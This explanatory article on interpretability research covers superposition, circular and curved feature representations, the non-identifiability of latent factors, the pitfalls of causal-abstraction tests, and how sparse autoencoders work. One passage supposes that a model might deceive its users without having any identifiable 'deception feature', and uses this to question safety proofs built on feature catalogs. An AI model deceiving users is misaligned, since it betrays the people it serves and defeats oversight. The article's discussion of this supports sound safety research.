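A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature will pick up interference from others. Superposition is the idea that networks still represent more features than they have neurons, because most features are inactive most of the time, which limits the interference.

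Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either 0 or 1, and the layer has a single dimension, in which it stores h = f₁ − f₂. To recover f₁, the readout takes h and replaces a negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU. To recover f₂, it does the same to −h. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, the possible cases are:

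| f₁ | f₂ | How often | h | Recovered f₁ | Recovered f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where the features cancel out and the layer looks the same as when neither is active. Storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ would be wrong 10% of the time. Sharing gives a lower total error whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

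A linear readout, which can only multiply h by a number and add an offset, does much worse. The best one for f₁ is 0.1 + 0.5h, which gives 0.6 when f₁ alone is active and −0.4 when f₂ alone is active. It can't ignore negative values, so f₂ disturbs the estimate whenever it is active. We can compare the two readouts using R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. If p is the chance that a feature is active, the ReLU readout scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 here and would be 0.99 if p were 1%. The best linear readout scores exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. A researcher who got a poor score with a linear readout could wrongly conclude that the feature wasn't there.

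How well two features can share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. If f₁ and f₂ never did, the readout would always be right, but if they always did, h would always be 0 and both would be lost. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* fit this pattern: features that tended not to occur together were more likely to share dimensions, and features that tended to occur together sometimes merged into one.

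Three features fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, with value 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. But when all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when none are active. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer could hold far more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that if k features can be active together, the width needed for a single linear readout to work for every combination grows nearly as fast as k².

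They count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a readout can still recover the features. The rotated rain and sprinkler directions are at right angles, so those features are not in superposition. Superposition is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis because each feature still has one direction.

### Circles of days and a curve for counting

Some representations seem to need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such representations in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). In both models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another.

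They needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. They define a feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. Two dog breeds would be an example of parts that are never active together if each breed had its own perpendicular direction, since a dog is usually described as one breed.

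The circle of days doesn't split neatly into two separate features, one for each coordinate. With Monday at the rightmost point and the days going counterclockwise, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, 0.62 of the radius, and only their vertical positions distinguish them. The coordinates also aren't independent, since a horizontal position of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical ones. Real activations don't fit this pattern exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a group of features is, as a matter of degree. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary entries, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th by a combined score.

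A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic because moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day, even when the count runs into the next week. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the model's activation to a different day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

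Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly toward Sunday, and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea, mainly on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the circle is better understood as seven separate states:

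- **Moving around the circle.** They pushed an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.
- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by about a minute, but an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
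- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the representation toward the center of the circle, and not around it toward the other day.

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so a concept like color might behave differently. They also aren't sure that low sensitivity reliably identifies the states a model normally uses. Their results are evidence against a continuous weekday scale, but not against the circular arrangement, since the definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity.

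Counting is a clearer example of a curve. The forum post asked whether a quantity such as length would have a single direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Including the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line before "aluminum". The model receives text as chunks of varying length, so it has to work out how many characters are on the line.

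When Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters in a line, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear readout of the count from an early layer still has an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the model represents length along a single direction. They think the curve is a compromise, because a straight line can't keep 150 values distinct enough and a separate dimension for each would be wasteful. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses this curve.

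The curve can also be described with ordinary features. A dictionary method found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both, and their relative strengths give a position along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two views of the same thing. They found the features more useful for getting started, and the curve simpler for explaining how the model compares the count with the line width. They warn that working out a description like the curve takes a lot of researcher time, and is hard when nobody knows in advance what quantity to look for.

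### Could a circle be made of ordinary features?

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how a circle can arise from a set of one-dimensional features. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress each record and rebuild it. In the main example, the network compressed the 10,000 yes-or-no entries into 1,000 dimensions. Each word is one feature, so the features are known, and the network is given no explicit information about calendars.

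The directions for the twelve months nevertheless formed a circle. Neighboring months tend to appear in the same passages, and the same circle shows up in the raw word counts, without any network. Interference between features, which only did harm in the example of h = f₁ − f₂, can help when the features are correlated. For example, if a passage mentions December, the overlap between the directions for "December" and "Christmas" raises the network's estimate for "Christmas", which is often right.

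This arrangement appeared mainly when the network had few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the table above, and with twelve dimensions, it gave each feature its own.

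So a circle of months in a language model isn't enough to show that the model has a single two-dimensional feature for the time of year, because it might instead have twelve month features with overlapping directions. Engels and colleagues' test doesn't rule this out, since it considers only splits into perpendicular parts. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate weekday states, which fits this account well, though they didn't test where the arrangement came from. But the word-record network is far simpler than a language model and only had to rebuild its input, so it can explain how the circle arises without explaining what a larger model does with it. When a model moves around the circle to answer a question about dates, the position on the circle is the variable it is using, regardless of how the months came to be arranged that way.

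### Knowledge without a feature

Circles and curves still fit a broader version of the feature hypothesis, in which some features have several dimensions. Engels and colleagues propose this version, but they aren't sure why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features. Smith's deeper objection is that some of a network's knowledge may not be represented as features at all.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some knowledge is tacit. A chess player probably has some mental picture of the board. But if they also needed a stored rule for how knights move, they would need some way to apply it, and that ability can't always consist of looking up another rule. At some point, a process has to do the right thing without looking up a rule. Finding a feature for Arabic text raises a similar problem, because we still have to explain what causes the network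 to activate it. The network might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar.

Smith's clearest example of tacit knowledge is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. The preference is real, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the system. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model's weights, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. He has since written that he should have been confident enough to call the strong hypothesis wrong.

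Looking for features is still useful, and it is a large part of Smith's own job. He is concerned about plans to prove that a model is safe by listing everything it represents. Researchers would learn something important if they found a feature for deceiving users and changing it changed the model's behavior. But the model might still deceive people even if they searched the whole catalog and found no such feature.

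## Can features be identified without assuming anything about their structure?

Even a complete catalog of directions would help only if its entries were the network's own features, but researchers can usually divide the same activations in many other ways that fit just as well. The pavement examples had the same problem on a small scale, since infinitely many tables for the hidden "wet" node matched the diary and the arrow between season and rain could point either way.

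Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. A coin with an unknown chance of heads is identifiable, because enough flips reveal the chance. But suppose a computer simulates the flips by drawing a number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. This model isn't identifiable, because the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, so neither more flips nor a better fitting method could distinguish them.

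### Why rotated factors fit equally well

Suppose two independent quantities determine the activations of a layer with two neurons: how formal a text is, z₁, and how cheerful it is, z₂. Each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) × e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Let a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which is high for formal, cheerful text, and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which is high for formal, gloomy text. Then a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², because the cross terms cancel. This change of variables is a rotation, which doesn't stretch anything, so a and b have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂. They are therefore also independent standard normal variables.

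If one researcher claims that the layer represents formality and cheerfulness, and another claims that it represents a and b, their models predict exactly the same activations. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle, since the density depends only on the distance from zero. Statisticians call this the factor rotation problem. Larger layers have the same problem. Once the means are known, a normal distribution contains no information beyond its variances and covariances. A layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 of those, fewer than the 262,144 coordinates of the 512 directions that a researcher wants to find.

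The problem disappears if the factors have a different distribution. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. If a is √2 or −√2, the factors are equal, so b must be 0. If a is 0, they differ, so b must be √2 or −√2. Because b depends on a, a researcher looking for independent factors can rule out a and b.

Independent component analysis (ICA) identifies factors by assuming that they are independent. If they are, at most one of them is normally distributed, and the observations are an invertible linear mixture of them, with as many observations as factors, then the data determine the factors up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. One way to find the factors is to look for the directions in which the data are least normally distributed, since a sum of independent quantities is usually closer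 to normal than the quantities themselves. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate sources of brain activity that are mixed together in their sensor recordings.

### What happens if the mixing can be any function

ICA assumes that the mixing is linear. Without that assumption, a construction that Darmois published in 1952 can produce independent "factors" from almost any data. For example, given the heights and weights of a large group of adults, we could calculate each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so height and percentile are independent. Because the two together also determine weight, they could be mistaken for the factors that generated the data.

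But someone could also start with weight and calculate each person's height percentile among people of the same weight, or start with height plus weight, or with any other combination. Each choice gives two independent factors that reproduce the data perfectly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because any measured variable could count as a factor. It also explains that non-normality no longer helps, because a percentile can be converted into any distribution.

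In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and showed how to construct families of them. They also showed that if there are two factors and the mixing function preserves angles at small scales, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some other assumptions.

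Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor, such as the brightness of an object in a picture, changes only one number in the representation. They showed that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same.

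For example, suppose a program draws a square whose position and brightness are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. We can convert each number to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair as above, and convert back. The two new numbers are also independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. Position 0.84 and brightness 0.50 become (0.76, 0.76). If only the brightness rises to 0.84, both new numbers change, giving (0.92, 0.50). A second program could take the new pair, undo the conversion and draw exactly the same pictures. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them.

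Locatello and colleagues then tested whether this matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose real factors, such as shape and position, they knew. They used six methods, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting, and scored how well each model separated the factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

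Good models did exist, but researchers couldn't pick them out without already knowing the factors. Measures that don't require this knowledge, such as how well a model rebuilds its images, gave no consistent guidance. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the setting that had scored best elsewhere. When the images and scoring method were the same and only the starting point differed, this did at least as well as choosing a model at random in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the scoring method was different too.

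The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method could use. The theorem also concerns the factors that generate the data, which a network might not represent. The obstacle still applies to the search for features, because researchers treat a layer's activations as data and look for the factors that generated them.

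### Diagrams that fit the same records

Probabilistic models have the same problem even if every variable is visible and labeled. Here are the chances of rain and wet pavement from the original network, leaving out the other variables:

| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4581 | 0.0419 |
| No rain | 0.1890 | 0.3110 |

One diagram has an arrow from rain to wet pavement. Its tables give rain a probability of 0.5, and wet pavement a probability of 0.916 with rain and 0.378 without. Another diagram has an arrow from wet pavement to rain. Its tables give wet pavement a probability of 0.6471, and rain a probability of 0.708 if the pavement is wet and 0.119 if it is dry. Multiplying the entries gives the same four joint probabilities for both diagrams, up to rounding. The arrow between any two variables can be reversed this way, because the calculation only uses the definition of conditional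 probability.

With three variables, the data can rule out some diagrams. If rain wets the pavement and wet pavement is slippery, the arrows run from rain to wet to slippery. Reversing both arrows fits the data equally well, and so does having wet point to both rain and slippery. In all three diagrams, rain doesn't help predict slipperiness once the pavement's state is known. But the data would rule out a diagram in which rain and slippery both point to wet, because rain and slipperiness would then be unrelated overall, and the diary would show that they are related.

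Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved the general rule in 1990. Two diagrams can fit exactly the same distributions if they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where two unconnected variables both point into a third. In the pavement network, this fixes the arrows from rain and the sprinkler into wet. It also fixes the arrow from wet to slippery, since reversing it would add another such pair. Season could still cause both rain and the sprinkler, rain could cause the season and the season the sprinkler, or the sprinkler could cause the season and the season rain. A long enough diary narrows the 28 ways to point the five arrows without making a loop down to these three. That assumes the diary includes every shared cause and no effects happen to cancel out.

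We know that rain doesn't cause seasons, of course, but not from the diary.

### What breaks the tie

An intervention can show which way a causal arrow points. Someone could hose the pavement on randomly chosen days and record whether it rains. If rain causes wet pavement, it will still rain on about half of the hosed days, whereas if wet pavement caused rain, it would rain on about 71% of them.

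Non-normal variables can also reveal the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose a cause x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and its effect is y = x + e, where the noise e is also 1 or −1 and is independent of x. To treat y as the cause instead, we would write x = y/2 + (x − e)/2 and call the last term noise. But that term is always 0 when y is 2 or −2, and always 1 or −1 when y is 0. Because it depends on y, it can't be independent noise, so the backward description fails. If x and e were normal, both descriptions would work. The same arithmetic ruled out the rotated factors, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show that one problem can be turned into the other.

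Observing an extra variable that changes the factors' distributions, such as the kind of text, can also help identify them. Suppose formality has a variance of 1 in emails and 4 in letters, while cheerfulness has a variance of 1 in both. In emails, every rotation of the two factors fits. In letters, a and b have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they aren't independent. Only the original factors are independent in both kinds of text.

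The same approach works with nonlinear mixing, which neither independence nor non-normality could solve. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs in which the extra variable can be a period of time, a patient or a country. In one of them, there must be more of these groups than dimensions in the data, and the factors' distributions must vary enough between groups. The approach still recovers each factor only up to an unknown function, and the simplest models can recover only the factor's square. The order of events in a time series can also help, because each factor must be independent of every other factor's past and future, which rules out many of the false solutions that Darmois's construction allows.

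### When can a sparse dictionary recover the features?

Researchers who study neural networks most often assume sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. In the rotated example from the previous section, a layer with two neurons stored rain and the sprinkler in directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. We can compare ways of describing its activations by the average number of nonzero entries each one needs:

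| Chance that each feature is active | Rain and sprinkler directions | One entry for each neuron | Separate entries for "only rain", "only sprinkler" and "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.99 |

If the features are rare, a search for the sparsest description would select the rain and sprinkler directions, because they need fewer entries than the neurons do. If each feature is active more than two-thirds of the time, the search would select the neurons instead. If the dictionary has room for a third entry, the sparsest description always includes a separate entry for "both", even though the two features are independent. Sparsity can therefore distinguish between rotations that otherwise fit equally well, but it doesn't always select the features that generated the data.

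Shi and colleagues separate two questions that theorems about sparse recovery address. One is whether a method can recover the features' values given their directions. Under suitable conditions on the directions, it can recover them exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(d/k), where d is the number of features and k is the largest number active at once. With a million features and 50 active, that is about 500 times a constant. The method has to search for the sparsest combination of directions that fits each activation, which takes more computation than multiplying by a fixed set of weights.

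Shi and colleagues describe two positive results on the harder question of whether the method can find the directions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that a version of the sparse autoencoder recovers the features if the activations come from a particular statistical model. In 2026, Liu considered functions that add up responses to several directions, as a layer of neurons does. An algorithm can find those directions, even if there are more of them than dimensions, if it can choose the inputs and observe noisy outputs. Choosing the inputs is a kind of intervention, which isn't possible for a dictionary that learns from a fixed collection of activations.

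Other results are negative. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies an idealized case in which all features are independent and equally likely to be active. Its definition of full recovery ignores the order of the dictionary entries and allows extra ones that are always zero. Shi and colleagues report that in the cases analyzed, the autoencoders with the lowest training penalty achieved full recovery only if the features were extremely sparse. Other work from 2026 finds that different dictionaries can do equally well on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders and related methods.

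*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, without further assumptions, methods that rebuild activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. The layer only ever contains the sum of the features' directions, and every way of splitting that sum fits equally well. This might affect a language model's representations of a language and its alphabet, if the model rarely saw one without the other.

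It isn't clear that real sparse autoencoders satisfy the conditions of the positive theorems. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even a correct dictionary gives each activation a unique sparse description only if its directions don't overlap too much, and researchers don't know whether trained dictionaries meet this requirement. The autoencoders' encoders also do little more than multiply by fixed weights, which may be too simple to find the sparsest description. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that proofs of a single best dictionary under very general conditions exist only for unusual versions of the problem. For standard versions, it relies on local results, which show what a dictionary must look like if no small change would improve it, though a quite different dictionary could still do better.

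*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that current methods fail to recover features that are recoverable in principle. It presents this failure as a measure of how far the methods fall short, and does not claim that recovery is impossible.

### Many explanations of one computation

Explaining a whole computation might be easier than finding features one at a time, because the parts of the explanation have to fit together and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks so small that they could list the possible explanations.

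Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm checks whether "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another checks whether "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. An explanation should specify which algorithm the network uses and where it carries out each step.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, but a unit's values often allow more than one description. For example, a unit that adds A and B outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and "A and B" if we count only 2 as "on". The researchers kept only sets of descriptions whose gates were consistent with one another, but each circuit still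 had about 536 valid sets on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for it in the network. To test whether a unit holds the value of "A and B", one runs the network with both inputs at 1 and copies the unit's value into a run with A at 1 and B at 0. The same swap in the algorithm makes "A and B" true while "A or B" stays true, which changes the output from 1 to 0. If the unit holds "A and B", the network's output should change in the same way. The researchers tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

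As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training the network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

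These counts probably exaggerate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. If a network computes "A or B" twice, both explanations are correct. But this doesn't explain how one network can match two different algorithms. Simplicity never singled out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject an explanation because it has one more unit than another. They suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation would have to account for the whole network's state and include a justification for whatever it leaves out.

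### Matching any network to any algorithm

In these tests, each variable of the algorithm had to correspond to particular units. But features often lie in directions that don't line up with units, so researchers also allow an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They swap values there, then use the map to convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

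They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its layers to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
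- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can work out the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variables, and store them separately. After a swap, the map can choose an activation that makes the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network then passes the test, although it may never have calculated those variables.

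Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned. In their task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the alignment map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of interventions. So did a model with 410 million weights at nearly every stage of its training, although it began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once that model was fully trained.

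This is strong evidence that a perfect score with a flexible map means very little, but the theorem proves only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to extreme overfitting. When they tested a map on names it hadn't seen in training, it did badly, so testing on new cases can catch some false matches. It can't catch them all, because the maps that worked on random networks also worked on sentences outside their training data.

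Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose one neuron is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, but no later layer reads it. A second neuron is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher might test the direction halfway between the two. Copying the value along this direction from a rainy case into a dry one raises both neurons from 0 to 0.5. The second neuron then changes the output, which wrongly suggests that the network uses its record of rain.

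*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps found false features, which link causally unrelated parts of a network so that together they imitate the variable researchers were looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps were more likely to find false features, but simple rotations sometimes missed meaningful representations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

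### How much has to be assumed?

Features can't be identified from activations alone. Even if the features are independent and the data is unlimited, infinitely many sets of features fit the activations. A researcher has to add an assumption about the features, how the layer combines them, or what else the researcher can observe or change.

Some of these assumptions are mild, and some can be checked. A linear mixture with no more factors than neurons can be identified if the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, and researchers can check whether the recovered factors look normal. Identifying features in superposition requires a stronger assumption, usually sparsity. Even then, the features must not always occur together, and their directions must not overlap too much.

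Linearity is harder to check. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do. But researchers who use linear maps will rarely find anything else, as Smith's objection about directions suggests. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case whether to assume linearity. They found that the success of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely than the success of flexible maps did. They take this as an intuitive reason to favor linearity, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

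Unlike the household with its diary, people who study neural networks can inspect the weights. In the example of formality and cheerfulness, a unit in the next layer might output z₁ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A researcher who prefers a and b would still find that this unit reads (a + b)/√2, which equals z₁. The weights therefore determine which directions the next layer reads, whatever the distribution of activations. But those directions may also be mixed, as with the cat-and-car neuron.

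A unique answer may not always be necessary. Three diagrams of the pavement fit the diary, and in all three, rain wets the pavement and wet pavement is slippery. Similarly, researchers could trust the parts of an explanation that appear in every decomposition that passes their tests. Méloux and colleagues also note that two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. For some purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts a network's behavior or lets people change it. That standard is too weak for the catalogs that Smith worries about, because another decomposition that fits equally well might contain a feature missing from them.

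## How do current methods extract features from a network, and what does each assume?

Different sets of features can fit equally well, so any method that returns only one set must make assumptions that rule out the others. These assumptions are easiest to see by following each method's steps.

### Linear probes

A researcher who already has a property in mind can test for it with a linear probe. To find out whether a layer represents rain, they collect thousands of texts, label each one as mentioning rain or not, and record the layer's activations on each. They then fit one weight per neuron and an offset so that the weighted sum predicts the label. The probe's accuracy on new texts shows how well a linear function of that layer's activations can detect mentions of rain.

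A quicker version subtracts the average activation on dry days from the average on rainy days and treats the difference as the direction for rain. This can go wrong when properties are correlated. For example, the two-neuron layer stores rain along (0.71, 0.71) and the sprinkler along (0.71, −0.71). In the pavement network, the sprinkler runs on 18% of rainy days and 42% of dry ones, so the difference between the averages is the rain direction minus 0.24 times the sprinkler direction. The result is (0.54, 0.88), about 13 degrees from the true rain direction. A fitted probe would get this case right, because it can learn weights that ignore the sprinkler.

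Someone has to name a property before training a probe for it, so properties that no one thinks to name never get probed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls this approach top-down because it starts from high-level concepts and looks for them in the network.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout can recover many properties even from networks with random weights. They also describe a 2023 study in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction penalty by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

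### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties to look for. The researcher records a layer's activations on a very large amount of text and trains a small network to reconstruct each activation. This network's hidden layer is usually much wider than the original layer, but most of its units are inactive on any given input. Each unit is called an SAE latent. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. They used 8 billion activations and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, focusing on one with 4,096.

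The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how active each latent is. For latent i and activation x, its strength is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here b is a fixed baseline, eᵢ is a list of weights with one entry per neuron, and cᵢ is an offset. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions:

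x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The number λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Each direction dᵢ has length 1 because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Finding the sparsest combination of directions exactly is NP-hard, and this encoder approximates it with one round of multiplication. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model couldn't access, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it without testing it.

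### Two features that occur together

Suppose a two-neuron layer stores rain in the direction (1, 0), at 0°, and the sprinkler in the direction (−0.5, 0.87), at 120°. On a day with both, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1 and points at 60°.

Let the baseline be zero and λ be 0.2. If the dictionary contains only the rain and sprinkler directions, the loss for this activation is lowest when each latent has a strength of 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, for a total of 0.36. If the dictionary also has an entry at 60°, that entry can reconstruct the activation by itself with a strength of 0.9. The squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19.

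If there is a spare entry, training can lower the loss by using it for "rain and sprinkler", even if the network never treats the two as a unit. The encoder can easily make each of the three latents output 1 on its own kind of day and 0 on the other two. Each latent takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction, doubles it and subtracts 1.

This also changes the meaning of the original entries. The latent at 0° is now inactive on days with both rain and the sprinkler, so it represents "rain without the sprinkler". Shi and colleagues describe this problem, called absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one in some contexts. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be inactive for "sprinkler" if another latent covers that word.

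Merged entries can displace real features. Suppose rain and the sprinkler occur together in 1% of inputs, and a wider layer also has a rare feature, at right angles to both, that occurs in 0.1%. An entry for the pair lowers the loss by 0.17 each time the pair occurs, or 1.7 per thousand inputs. An entry for the rare feature lowers the loss from 1 to 0.19 each time the feature occurs, a reduction of 0.81 per thousand inputs. If the dictionary has only one free entry, using it for the pair gives the lower loss.

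### Changes to the basic design

Later designs mostly change how the encoder decides which latents are active. In the example, the best strength was 0.9 instead of the true value of 1 because the penalty favors smaller numbers. Gated sparse autoencoders correct this underestimate by using one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength, with the penalty applied only to the first.

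JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes 0, and a reading above it stays the same. Suppose interference from other features produces readings of up to 0.5. An ordinary ReLU latent can remove the interference by subtracting 0.5 from every reading, but then true strengths of 1 and 2 become 0.5 and 1.5, so the second looks three times as strong as the first instead of twice. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 removes the interference and keeps the true strengths at 1 and 2.

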